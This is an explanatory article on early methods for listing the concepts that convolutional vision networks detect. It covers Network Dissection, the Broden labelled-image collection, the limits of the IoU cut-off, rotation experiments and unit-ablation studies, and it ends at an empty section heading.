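# Network Dissection and Concept Activation Vectors: Early Inventories of the Concepts in Vision Models

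## Convolutional networks, their units, and the idea of a concept inventory

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that takes in an image as a grid of numbers and outputs a score for each of a fixed set of classes, such as "bedroom" or "ostrich". It computes these scores through several layers of intermediate numbers. Programmers choose the number and size of the layers, but training determines what the numbers in them represent, so someone has to examine the trained network to find out.

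From 2017, researchers began to check systematically which parts of a trained network reacted to which concepts, using images that people had labelled with words such as "lamp", "striped" or "grass". The result was a kind of inventory, which might list one part of the network as detecting lamps and another as detecting grass. Such an inventory can contain only concepts that somebody thought to list beforehand, and how much these methods miss for that reason has been in question ever since.

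Convolutional networks dominated computer vision from roughly 2012 to 2020, and another design, the transformer, took over from 2021, according to *Image Classification with CNNs*, a Stanford lecture by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025). But concept inventories started with convolutional networks, and the idea is easiest to explain there.

### From pixels to activation maps

The basic operation is small enough to do by hand. MIT's *Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024), a set of course notes, uses a row of ten pixels, where 1 is bright and 0 is dark:

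0 0 1 1 1 0 1 0 0 0

The filter is three numbers: −1, +1, −1. Lay it over three neighbouring pixels, multiply each pixel by the filter number on top of it, add up the results and write the sum in the place of the middle pixel. Then move one step along and do it again. The whole row gives:

0 −1 0 −1 0 −2 1 −1 0 0

The output is positive only at the bright pixel with a dark neighbour on each side, so these three numbers act as a detector for isolated bright dots.

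The same method works for real images, with more numbers. Li and colleagues give the example of an image of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel. Their filter covers a patch of 5 by 5 pixels in all three colours, so it has 75 weights. At each position, the network multiplies each weight by the value under it, adds up the products and adds a constant. The patch fits into 32 − 5 + 1 = 28 positions across and 28 down, so one filter turns the image into a 28 by 28 grid of numbers, called the filter's activation map for the image. Six filters give six maps, which together make up a layer.

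The network then sets negative numbers in the maps to zero. The next layer processes the six maps in the same way that the previous layer processed the three colours. Its ten filters, each with 5 by 5 by 6 weights, produce ten maps of 24 by 24. Filters in later layers depend on larger parts of the image, because each number in the second layer depends on a patch of the first layer's maps, and each number in that patch depends on a patch of pixels. Many networks also shrink the maps between layers ("pooling") and finish with layers in which each filter gives a single number for the whole image.

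A unit is one such filter, together with the maps it produces. LeCun (1989), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, described a map as the result of scanning the image with a single neuron. This matters for the inventories because the neuron uses the same weights at every position. A unit that detects lamps therefore detects them anywhere in the room, and its activation map shows where.

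A direction is a weighted combination of units. At each position of the 28 by 28 grid, the example network has six numbers, one per unit, which form a vector. Multiplying each number by a chosen weight and adding the results gives a new number that no single unit gives. For example, if one unit is active for dogs and bathtubs, and another for bathtubs and sinks, neither unit detects only dogs. Subtracting the second from the first gives 1 − 0 = 1 for dogs, 1 − 1 = 0 for bathtubs and 0 − 1 = −1 for sinks, so the direction (1, −1) picks out dogs. A single unit is also a direction, with weight 1 on itself and 0 on all the others. Anyone making an inventory therefore has to decide whether to list units or directions, and there are infinitely many directions.

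### Why nobody chooses what a unit detects

For a long time, people designed the features in vision systems by hand. The textbook chapter *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks (AlexNet)*, from Dive into Deep Learning, notes that papers presenting new hand-designed feature functions were a whole genre of computer-vision research until 2012. Even some early neural networks for reading digits had hand-chosen constants in their first layers. LeCun's 1989 network instead learned all of its connections.

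The network learned its weights by backpropagation, which works roughly as follows. The weights start out random. The network processes a training image, and the program compares the output scores with the correct answer. LeCun's network had ten outputs, one per digit, and the target was +1 for the right digit and −1 for the other nine. The program then works backwards through the layers, calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many times over the whole training set.

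Training supplies the correct answer only for the network's final output. A photograph may be labeled as a bedroom, but no one specifies that unit 13 should detect lamps. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) write in a review of the field that the layers of features "are not designed by human engineers". They describe a typical progression in which the first layer detects edges, the next detects arrangements of edges, and later layers detect parts of objects and then objects.

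Features that nobody designed can still appear consistently in training. AlexNet, the 2012 network that made convolutional designs famous, is an example. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton split it across two graphics processors, with limited connections between the halves. In a passage that the blog singsongallalong quotes, they report that the filters on one processor became largely indifferent to colour and those on the other largely specific to colour. This happened in every run, whatever the random starting weights, although nobody had designed either half to specialise in colour.

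### What researchers knew before 2017

The most direct way to find out what a unit detects is to show people the images that activate it most and ask them. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) did this with two networks of the same design. One had learned to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedroom or art gallery. The other had learned to sort 1.3 million images from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, into 1,000 object categories.

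They first worked out which part of an image a unit responded to. They covered an 11-by-11-pixel square, recorded how much the unit's activation changed, and repeated this at about 5,000 positions per image. In the last convolutional stage of the scene network, the region that affected a unit was on average 72 pixels wide, although the architecture allowed up to 195.

Zhou and colleagues then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to look at the 60 image regions that activated each unit most strongly. Workers described the common theme in their own words, marked the images that didn't fit it, and sorted the theme into one of six groups ranging from simple elements and colours to whole scenes. They were given no fixed vocabulary because it might bias them or hide interesting properties. A unit passed if more than 75% of its images fit the theme, and around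 60% of units in each layer did.

The scene network was trained without object labels, yet in its last convolutional stage 15 units detected buildings, 9 detected people and 6 detected lamps, with each of the 6 lamp units responding most to a different type of lamp. An object's usefulness for recognizing scenes explains its number of units better than its frequency does. The number of units per object correlated at 0.54 with how often the object occurs in scene photographs, and at 0.84 with how often it is the best clue to the type of scene.

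The work of Zhou and colleagues gives two reasons to be cautious about concluding that networks represent images in terms of nameable objects. First, 115 of the 256 units in that stage did not detect objects, and the researchers could not say whether this reflected incomplete learning or some other code built from textures or parts. Second, the best early evidence for nameable units came from scene recognition, a task where names were likely to fit. Zhou and colleagues explain that scenes make a convenient test because a bedroom, for example, consists of things that have names. In a face, one would expect the meaningful parts to be the eyes, nose and mouth, but those are the parts people have words for, and different parts might matter for recognition.

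Other researchers doubted that units were worth naming in the first place. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wrote φ(x) for the vector of activations that a layer produces for an image x. To study unit *i* in the usual way, one looks for the images with the largest value of

⟨φ(x), e_i⟩

where e_i is the vector with a 1 in place *i* and 0 everywhere else, so that the product is simply the activation of unit *i*. Szegedy and colleagues replaced e_i with a random vector v and looked at the top images again. On handwritten digits and on AlexNet, the images for a random direction seemed to belong together just as well as those for a single unit. They concluded that the meaning sits in the space of activations as a whole and not in the individual units.

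If randomly remixing a layer's units gave an equally good inventory of concepts, an inventory of the original units would be arbitrary. But the evidence for this was thin, because Szegedy and colleagues judged by eye from rows of pictures, and people are good at finding a theme in such rows. In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues later counted matches with labelled concepts and found far fewer after a random remixing.

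Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, left the meaning of units aside and measured whole layers. Their tool, the linear probe, is a small separate classifier that someone trains on the activations h of one layer:

f(h) = softmax(Wh + b)

Here W holds one row of weights per class, b holds constants, and the softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Each row of W is a direction in the sense above. Only the probe is trained, while the network stays fixed, so the probe's error shows how easily a weighted sum can read the class off that layer. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers placed at many points of the network. In ResNet-50, a deep network for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, a probe on the raw pixels was wrong 99% of the time. The error was 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last, with an almost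 perfectly steady fall in between. Training directly optimizes only the last layer's output for classification, so the steady fall across the middle layers is a by-product.

Probes can test for more than the classes of the original task. Alain and Bengio pose the general question as "Is there any information about factor ____ present in this part of the model?", and a person has to fill in the blank. A successful probe shows that the information is present and easy to extract, but not that the network has learned the concept. On a small network for handwritten digits, probes reached an error of 2%, against 8% on the raw pixels, before the network had been trained and while its layers were still random.

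### Coverage of the list and coverage of the network

Researchers can use an inventory to find out which of the listed concepts are present in a network, or how much of what the network has learned is on the list. People easily confuse these two questions.

A hypothetical toy network has learned exactly ten features. Four of them are "lamp", "bed", "grass" and "striped". The other six are patterns that English has no common word for, such as a curve that opens to the left below a bright patch, or the boundary between a fine texture and a smooth one. A researcher tests the network for six concepts: lamp, bed, grass, striped, wheel and red. Only the first four match. The researcher may well report, correctly, that the network has learned most of the concepts tested (four of six, or 67%). But those matches cover only four of the network's ten features, or 40%.

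Now change the network and keep the list, or keep the network and double the list:

| | Ten features, six words | Forty features, six words | Ten features, twelve words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Share of the list found in the network | 67% | 67% | 42% |
| Share of the network's features on the list | 40% | 10% | 50% |

With forty features, the researcher sees the same result as before, although the list now misses 90% of the network. With twelve words, the score on the list worsens even though the description of the network improves. The score therefore can't be used to estimate, even roughly, how much of the network the list covers.

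The toy example specifies how many features the network has, which nobody knows for a real network. Bau and colleagues summarise a layer by its "unique detectors", the number of different listed concepts that match at least one unit. In the toy example, this number is 4, but the total of 10 features would be unknown in a real network. They acknowledge that a unit that matches an understandable concept will score badly if the concept is missing from their collection.

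They also have some evidence of how often that happens. People agreed on a human-written description for 57 of the 96 units in the first layer of a scene network. For those 57 units, raters accepted the label from the list in 37% of cases, while a second group of raters accepted the human description in 82%. In the fifth layer the figures were 71% and 91%. The list did worst in the early layer, where it had too few words for simple colours and textures. The comparison covers only features that people could describe when asked, so it leaves out the other 39 first-layer units.

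Counting units doesn't give the missing denominator either, because a layer of 256 units doesn't necessarily have 256 features. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) generated images to activate particular units in a network's late layers and got hybrids, such as a yellow dog merged with a bathtub. It found that these units tend to respond to several different concepts, and acknowledged that little was known about what they do. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) describes one possible explanation that researchers have since proposed, called superposition, in which a network encodes more features than it has units by giving them directions that overlap slightly. If so, a layer of 256 units might hold 300 features or several thousand.

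This makes broad claims for inventories hard to check. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), by Bau and several of the same colleagues, concludes that observing and manipulating units makes it possible "to understand the structure of the knowledge that the network has learned". The claim is plausible for the part of that knowledge that matches the list, and the experiments behind it are good. But we cannot tell from a count of matches how large that part is.

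## Network Dissection: matching single units to 1,197 labelled concepts

Network Dissection is the method behind those counts. In the 2014 study of scene networks, paid workers looked at the images that most activated each unit and named what they saw. Bau and colleagues automated the naming. They took images in which people had already marked things such as lamps, legs and grass, and checked whether a unit was active in the same places. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, describe the method in more detail and add several experiments.

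### Broden, the labelled images

Bau and colleagues built Broden (short for "Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset") from five image collections that other researchers had labelled for their own purposes. A program added colour labels by giving every pixel one of eleven common colour names.

| Category | Example | Labels | Average images per label | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | street | 468 | 38 | ADE |
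| Object | flower | 584 | 491 | ADE, Pascal-Context |
| Part | headboard | 234 | 854 | ADE, Pascal-Part |
| Material | metal | 32 | 1,703 | OpenSurfaces |
| Texture | swirly | 47 | 140 | Describable Textures Dataset |
| Colour | pink | 11 | 59,250 | Computed |

For most categories, the labels apply to individual pixels, so an image comes with an outline of each object and part. Scene and texture labels apply to the whole image.

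The five collections used different vocabularies, so Bau and colleagues merged synonyms until each label was one English word. They ignored positions such as "left" and "top", and they blocked 29 synonyms that were too general, such as "machine" for "car". One pixel can have several labels. For example, a pixel originally labelled "left front cat leg" has the labels "cat", "leg" and, if the cat is black, "black" in Broden. They left out labels with fewer than ten images.

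The category counts add up to 1,376, but Zhou and colleagues give a total of 1,197. Neither article explains the difference. Perhaps some words count in two categories, since a door can be an object in a room or a part of a car.

Scenes and objects make up about three quarters of the category counts, while colours, textures and materials together make up less than 7%. These proportions reflect what computer-vision researchers had found worth labelling, and nobody chose them with neural networks in mind.

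### How a unit gets its label

The method treats each unit as if its job were to outline one concept, and tests how well it does that for every concept on the list. It needs no training, only one pass of the images through the network. For a unit *k*, the steps are:

1. Run every Broden image *x* through the network and record the unit's activation map.
2. Pool the activations from all positions in all images, and find the value T that only the highest 0.5% of them exceed.
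3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the image's labels, filling in the values between grid points by interpolation. Mark every pixel where the result is at least T. The marked pixels form the unit's mask, M(x).
4. For each concept *c*, compare the mask with the pixels that have the label, L(x), and add up over the images:

   IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

The numerator counts pixels in both regions, and the denominator counts pixels in at least one.
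5. Give the unit the concept with the highest IoU if that IoU exceeds 0.04. Otherwise the unit gets no label.

Suppose a small collection has 1,000 images of 10,000 pixels each, or 10 million pixels in all. A unit's mask covers 0.5% of them, which is 50,000 pixels. Lamps cover 1%, or 100,000 pixels, and 30,000 of the mask's pixels lie on lamps. The two regions together cover 50,000 + 100,000 − 30,000 = 120,000 pixels, so the IoU is 30,000 / 120,000 = 0.25. If no other concept scores higher, the unit is a lamp detector.

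Even a perfect lamp unit could score at most 50,000 / 100,000 = 0.5 here, because its mask has only half as many pixels as the lamps do. This unit puts 60% of its mask on lamps and scores 0.25, half of that maximum.

### The ceiling on the score

The same limit applies to any concept whose share of the pixels, q, is larger than the mask's. In the best case, the whole mask lies inside the concept's region, so the overlap is 0.005 of all pixels and the combined area is q. The IoU can therefore be at most 0.005/q.

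If a fraction f of the mask lies on the concept, the IoU is 0.005f / (0.005 + q − 0.005f). Setting this equal to 0.04 and solving for f shows how demanding the cut-off is.

| Concept's share of the pixels | Highest possible IoU | Part of the mask that must lie on the concept to reach 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 8% |
| 1% | 0.50 | 12% |
| 2% | 0.25 | 19% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 42% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 81% |
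| 12.5% | 0.04 | 100% |
| 20% | 0.025 | Impossible |

So the same cut-off is lenient for small, rare concepts and strict for large, common ones. A unit can count as a detector of a concept that covers 1% of the pixels even if most of the unit's mask lies outside that concept. If a concept covers more than 12.5% of the pixels, no unit can count as its detector, however accurate the unit is.

These figures are approximate because interpolation changes the size of the mask a little. More importantly, the sums include only images with at least one label in the concept's category, since images without texture labels provide no way to check a texture unit. The mask covers about 0.5% of the total image area in the collection, but it might cover 2% of the area of images with texture labels and hardly any of the rest. The ceiling for a texture would then be 0.02/q, four times as high.

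Colours don't have this second complication, because every pixel in the collection has a colour name. Eleven colours share the pixels, so each covers about 9% on average, which puts the ceiling for an average colour at 0.055. A perfect detector of such a colour would only just pass, and a colour that covered more than an eighth of the pixels would have no detectors.

Zhou and colleagues chose the tight threshold on purpose. When they let the mask cover a larger share of the activations, more units got labels for colours, textures and other general concepts. In their examples, a unit sensitive to paintings and another sensitive to horses both matched "brown" best at a looser threshold. That fits the arithmetic, since a 4% mask (the loosest setting they compared across the layer) would raise the ceiling for an average colour from 0.055 to 0.44. Paintings and horses are surely the more informative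 labels, but the threshold partly determines whether an inventory of the same network consists of objects or colours.

### What raised and lowered the count

Bau and colleagues applied the method to many networks and compared the number of unique detectors, or different matched concepts, in each. The types of concept changed with depth, in line with the usual account of edges, then parts, then objects. In AlexNet, colours and textures dominated the first two layers (conv1 and conv2), and more objects and parts appeared in conv5, the last convolutional layer.

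MIT CSAIL's *102/256 units covering 64 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* lists the labelled units in one layer of 256. The best car unit has an IoU of 0.19. Six units share the label "grass", with scores from 0.13 down to 0.04, and 154 units have no label. Labels repeat more in an earlier layer, where MIT CSAIL's *101/384 units covering 38 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* lists nine grass units and at least seven tree units. MIT CSAIL's *99/256 units covering 61 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* gives many of the same conv5 units the same labels as the first listing, but it omits a grass unit that had scored 0.04 and adds a tree unit that scores 0.04. Counts like these depend somewhat on units right at the cut-off.

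Among architectures, ResNet had the most unique detectors, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this ranking favours big layers. When they divided each count by the number of units, VGG came first.

The training task had a large effect too. Networks trained to classify scenes had more unique detectors than networks trained to classify objects, which agrees with the 2014 finding that scene recognition encourages object detectors. Bau and colleagues also examined networks trained without human labels, on tasks such as reassembling an image from shuffled pieces or predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. These had many texture detectors and few object detectors, though the sound network had some for people and cars, which make recognizable noises. A network trained to colour in black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors,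 presumably because it had never received colour as input.

These results suggest that units come to match the concepts that help with the task. The networks trained without human labels may have learned just as much as the others, because Broden consists mostly of scenes and objects, and a network that had learned other things would get a low count on it.

The same doubt applies to an experiment with wider layers. Bau and colleagues removed the fully connected layers above AlexNet's conv5 and tripled its units from 256 to 768. Accuracy stayed within half a percentage point, and the number of unique detectors rose. Widening the layer further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few new concepts. They suggest that AlexNet may have reached its capacity for separating concepts, or that scene recognition may need only a limited number of them. A third possibility is that the additional units had learned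 features that Broden doesn't label. ResNet matched more concepts from the same list, so AlexNet hadn't matched every available label, but the count of unique detectors can't rule out that its additional units had learned unlabelled features.

Some changes to training affected the units' labels more than the network's accuracy. Batch normalization, which rescales the activations in each layer during training, considerably reduced the number of detectors, although accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. Without dropout, which switches off random units during training, the network had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Different random starting weights made little difference to the detector totals.

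Zhou and colleagues also tracked individual units as they took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet's objects and trained it further on scenes. Of the 256 units in conv5, 139 kept their label, and 109 of the other 117 changed to something visually similar in shape, texture, colour or type of object. One unit changed from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls, and in between its best label was "white" and then "crystalline". Given this shift, the unit was probably never sensitive to dogs as such. It may have responded to something like pale, streaky texture, and been labelled "dog" because dogs were what had that texture in the labelled images.

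### Missing words and bad matches

To check the labels, Bau and colleagues asked people on Mechanical Turk about the units of an AlexNet trained on scenes. A rater saw 15 images with the most active regions highlighted and answered whether a given word or phrase described most of those regions. Some phrases were the method's labels and others were human descriptions from the 2014 study, shown in random order without their source. The comparison includes only nameable units, meaning those whose human description other people had confirmed.

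| Layer | Units | Nameable units | Human description accepted | Method's label accepted | Accepted labels relative to all units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 57 | 82% | 37% | 22% |
| conv2 | 256 | 126 | 76% | 56% | 28% |
| conv3 | 384 | 247 | 83% | 54% | 35% |
| conv4 | 384 | 258 | 82% | 59% | 40% |
| conv5 | 256 | 194 | 91% | 71% | 54% |

The last column multiplies the acceptance rate by the share of units that were nameable. By that measure, people agreed with the method's descriptions of a little over half of the units in conv5 and less than a quarter of those in conv1.

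The listing with 102 labelled units probably belongs to the same kind of scene network, judging by its layer sizes and labels. If so, people could name 194 units in conv5 and the method labelled 102, so at least 92 units had a name that people accepted but did not pass the cut-off for a Broden label.

A label can fail because the right word isn't on the list, or because the word is there but the method picked another one. Both lower the acceptance rate, but only the first is a limit of the concept list. Bau and colleagues attribute the poor result in conv1 to missing words. Zhou and colleagues give the clearest example, a unit that detects the corner of a room. Room corners are easy to recognize but hard to name, and Broden has no label for them, so the unit would go unscored. They also mention units that detect something narrower than any label, such as the leg of a wooden stool. "Chair"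 would be roughly right for such a unit, but most pixels of most chairs would lie outside its mask, so the IoU would be low.

In conv1, though, missing words can't easily explain everything. In Zhou and colleagues' breakdown of the ratings by concept type, 36 of the layer's 57 nameable units were colour units. Raters accepted 92% of the human descriptions for these, but only 44% of the method's labels. Broden has names for the common colours, though some of these units may respond to shades or colour contrasts that its eleven words can't express. The ceiling could also explain the gap.

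If a unit's mask lies entirely on blue pixels and covers 0.5% of the dataset's pixels, and blue covers 9%, the unit's IoU with "blue" is 0.005 / 0.09, or about 0.056. If swimming pools also cover 0.2% of the pixels and 8% of the mask lies on them, the IoU with "swimming pool" is 0.0004 / (0.005 + 0.002 − 0.0004), or about 0.061. The method would label the unit "swimming pool", although 92% of its mask is on other blue things.

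It isn't known how often this happened. Raters could be asked to choose the best label for each unit from the full list. A better choice than the method's would show that the scoring was at fault, and finding no label that fitted would show that the list lacked the right concept. The published ratings don't include such a test, so the 37% in conv1 can't be used to measure how incomplete Broden is.

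The method labelled textures poorly even in the last layer, conv5. For the 23 nameable texture units there, raters accepted 96% of the human descriptions but only 39% of the method's labels. The corresponding figures were 90% and 75% for objects, and 81% and 86% for scenes, where the method did slightly better than people.

Sometimes it's hard to decide which label is wrong. People described one unit in conv4 as detecting windows, while the method labelled it "chequered". They described another as detecting horizontal lines, while the method labelled it "crosswalk". Both labels can fit the same image, because a façade full of windows forms a chequered pattern and a crosswalk is a set of lines. Choosing between them would require images that fit only one label, such as a chessboard or a single round window.

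### Rotating the units

The method assumes that single units are the right things to label. Szegedy and colleagues had judged rows of images by eye and found random directions as meaningful as units. Bau and colleagues had an automatic score, so they could count how many of each matched a concept.

Network Dissection applied a random rotation to the activations of the 256 conv5 units in the scene-trained AlexNet. Each of the 256 new units is then a weighted sum of all the old ones, with weights of magnitude around 1/16. The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors. If meaningful directions were common, it should have matched about as many concepts as before, although perhaps different ones. Partial rotations gave results in between, with fewer detectors the further the rotation went.

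The rotation removes no information, because reversing it just before the next layer gives exactly the same outputs as the original network. Zhou and colleagues instead retrained the upper layers on the rotated activations, and accuracy reached 51.7%, compared with 51.9% for the same retraining without rotation. They repeated the rotation ten times each on networks trained on scenes and on objects, and the number of detectors dropped in both.

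Their examples also suggest why Szegedy and colleagues reached a different conclusion. The top images for one random combination of units all seemed to show heads, but the combination's IoU over the whole collection was lower than that of the best single unit for heads. The top few images can look consistent even when responses to the rest of the collection are not.

The experiment is good evidence that some directions match labelled concepts better than others. But it compares units only with random directions, so a carefully chosen direction might still match a concept better than any unit does. Bau and colleagues concluded that training converges to a special set of axes, but they did not establish what makes them special.

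Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, trace the special status of single units to ReLU, the step that sets each unit's negative activations to zero. If two units have the values (1, −1), ReLU turns them into (1, 0). But if the pair is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Rotating first therefore changes the effect of ReLU. Godfrey and colleagues prove that the only invertible linear changes that avoid this are reordering the units and multiplying them by positive numbers, neither of which mixes units. Without ReLU, any invertible mixture of the units would work equally well.

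This predicts that units will lose their advantage where there is no ReLU. Godfrey and colleagues tested it on ResNet-50, which is built from blocks that each add their result to their own input. In the standard version, a ReLU follows the addition, and rotating the output lowered the number of units that matched concepts, as in AlexNet. They then trained a version without that ReLU. It still reached 76.1% accuracy on ImageNet, and rotation no longer lowered the number of matching units. In ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design that also has no ReLU at that point, rotation raised the number.

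The comparison is imperfect because the two ResNets differed in more than the ReLU. The standard one came with ready-made weights, while the modified one had its own training procedure. The networks without the ReLU also matched far fewer concepts on any choice of axes, so changing the axes could lower their count by less. But the rise in ConvNeXt is hard to explain if trained units are always the best axes. It seems safest to say that labelling single units makes sense for layers with a ReLU, and that it needs to be checked first in other layers.

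Even in a network with ReLU, the best axes for naming may not be the best for explaining decisions. In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) divided a middle layer of VGG16 into four groups of directions. They wanted each group to pick out a different kind of evidence for a class, such as the ball, the faces and the players' outfits for "basketball". They scored each division by removing the image patches that mattered most to each group and measuring how quickly the evidence for the class disappeared, with lower scores being better.

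Chormai and colleagues compared three kinds of groups in the VGG16 that Bau and colleagues had dissected, using two methods for deciding which patches matter. Lower scores are better. Under the first method, groups of directions that an algorithm had learned for the purpose scored 2.53, units grouped by their Network Dissection labels scored 3.03, and random groups scored 3.47. Under the second, the labelled groups again scored 3.03 and random groups scored 2.78, a difference within the margin of error. The comparison isn't quite even, because the random and learned groups all had the same size, while the size of a labelled group depended on how many units shared the label. Even so, the learned directions scored best under both methods without using a concept list.

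### Are the matches any good?

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), Freiesleben, a philosopher of machine learning, objects that even the best example units have an IoU of about 30%. He takes this to mean that the unit and the concept match only to 30%. He also calls the cut-off of 0.04 surprisingly low and notes that Bau and colleagues don't justify it.

The ceiling makes the first complaint much weaker. On their project page, Bau and colleagues show a ResNet unit for trains with an IoU of 0.293. If trains cover 1% of the pixels in the images that count toward the score, the highest possible IoU is 0.5, and 68% of this unit's mask falls on trains. Most of the apparent mismatch comes from train pixels outside the mask, which is so small that it has to miss at least half of all train pixels.

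The complaint about the cut-off is more convincing, at least for rare concepts. Freiesleben reports that up to 37 units in ResNet have the label "airplane". Zhou and colleagues mention airplane detectors with an IoU above 0.25, which implies that airplanes cover at most about 2% of the pixels (assuming again that the mask covers 0.5%). At 2%, a unit needs only 19% of its mask on airplanes to reach the cut-off. That is still nearly ten times the overlap expected from a randomly placed mask, so the label reflects a real association. But "airplane detector" overstates the match when about four fifths of the unit's mask falls on something else.

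A network can reasonably have many units for one concept. If grass covers 5% of the pixels, it would take ten masks of 0.5% to cover it all, and six grass units might each respond to a different sort of grass. This explanation is weaker for airplanes. Without overlap, 37 masks of that size would cover 18.5% of all pixels, so they must either overlap heavily or lie mostly on other things, and we can't tell which from the number of units alone.

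Freiesleben also objects that only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit in ResNet, the network with the most matches. The ceiling explains little of this shortfall. Where the labels in a category don't overlap, at most seven can each cover more than 12.5% of the pixels, so the ceiling can exclude only a few of the 1,197 concepts. Most of the unmatched concepts must have gone unmatched for other reasons. The network may not need them, or it may represent them with several units together, which Zhou and colleagues say the method can't detect. The figure of a quarter is the share of the list that was matched in ResNet, and it doesn't indicate how much of ResNet the list describes.

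He is right in his remaining objection that a match doesn't show whether the network uses the unit as the label suggests. The IoU compares a unit's activations with labels on the image and doesn't involve the layers after the unit. A unit could mark trains perfectly and have no influence on whether the network classifies a scene as a railway station. To find out, someone has to remove the unit and see what the network gets wrong.

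## Removing units to test whether their labels describe what they do

Suppose a small scene classifier has one unit that marks trains and another that marks rails, and it calculates the score for "railway station" as

0 × (train unit) + 3 × (rail unit)

The train unit might match the label "train" almost perfectly, but the classifier would give exactly the same answers without it.

Ablation can test whether a unit's label describes what the unit does. Researchers set the unit's output to zero for every image, leave the rest of the network unchanged, and see what the network gets wrong. If the network relies on the unit to detect trains, removing it should mostly cause mistakes about scenes with trains.

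A large loss after removing a unit is strong evidence that the network depended on it, but the network may also use a unit whose removal causes little loss. If two units detect trains and the later layers need only one of them, removing either one alone changes nothing, but removing both might cause a large loss. Ablation studies have disagreed partly for this reason and partly because they measured different kinds of loss.

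### Class selectivity and overall accuracy

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, tested whether the units that look most meaningful are also the most important. They gave each unit a class selectivity score:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 3 for ostriches and 1 for everything else scores (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5. The score is 0 if all classes activate the unit equally, and 1 if only one class activates it.

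Selectivity doesn't measure how well a unit matches a concept. Suppose a network has ten classes, five of which usually have grass in the picture, and one of its units detects grass perfectly. If that unit averages 1 for those five classes and 0 for the others, μ_rest is 4/9 and its selectivity is only 0.38. A unit that responds to a nameless pattern found only in pictures of frogs would have a selectivity of 1.

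Morcos and colleagues removed units from three networks: a small one for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten classes), and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They compared each unit's selectivity with how much removing it reduced the network's overall performance on test images. The correlation was 0.095 for the digits and −0.428 for CIFAR-10, where removing selective units did less damage than removing unselective ones. Most of the negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. Selective units were also no more important than the others in the ImageNet network.

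Other experiments also gave reason to doubt that a good network depends on a few special units. Networks trained to memorize randomly shuffled labels lost accuracy faster as units were removed than networks trained on the true labels. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, the five that did best on new images also tolerated the removal of units better than the five that did worst. Batch normalization made networks more robust to losing units and made their units less selective.

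Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that studying them might give a misleading picture of the network. But they noted that they had measured selectivity for classes, not features, so it was unclear whether the result applied to units such as lamp detectors.

### Losses in individual classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy was the wrong measure. They removed single units from AlexNet and ResNet18, trained on either ImageNet or images of 365 kinds of scene, and recorded how much accuracy dropped for each class.

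One unit in the conv5 layer of the scene-trained AlexNet responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points. For more than half of the conv5 units, removing the unit lowered accuracy by over 10 points in at least one class.

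This is invisible in the overall figure because that figure is an average across classes. A loss of 23 points in one of 365 classes lowers the average by 23/365, or about 0.06 points. In a network with 1,000 classes, even a loss of 50 points in one class would lower it by only 0.05.

Each class had only 200 test images, so the largest loss among the 365 classes for each unit will always include some chance variation. But chance alone should produce gains about as large as the losses, and the largest gains were slight. When Zhou and colleagues removed random directions instead of units, the losses in individual classes were smaller.

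When they removed several units in turn, each time choosing the one that hurt a given class most, the class lost 28 points on average after five units and more than 40 after ten. Removing random units made almost no difference.

The two sets of results are compatible. Zhou and colleagues also found, like the earlier study, that removing more selective units reduced overall accuracy less, but it reduced accuracy more for the worst-affected class. How well a unit matched a labelled concept also predicted the largest class loss, but less well than class selectivity did. They suggest that units that match concepts contribute to many classes. For example, a bed detector is useful for recognizing bedrooms, youth hostels and hotel rooms.

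They then trained a simple classifier to predict which class each unit's removal would hurt most, using the conv5 units of three AlexNets for training and those of two others for testing. It picked the right class for 38.67% of units using each unit's overlap with all the concepts, compared with 38.08% using class selectivity. The two test networks have only 512 conv5 units between them, so the difference is 198 correct predictions against 195, though Zhou and colleagues say that concept overlap did better. Both results are far above what guessing among 365 classes would usually achieve. Concept overlap therefore carries information about a unit's role in classification, although this test used all of the unit's overlaps and not just its best label.

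### Training networks to be less selective

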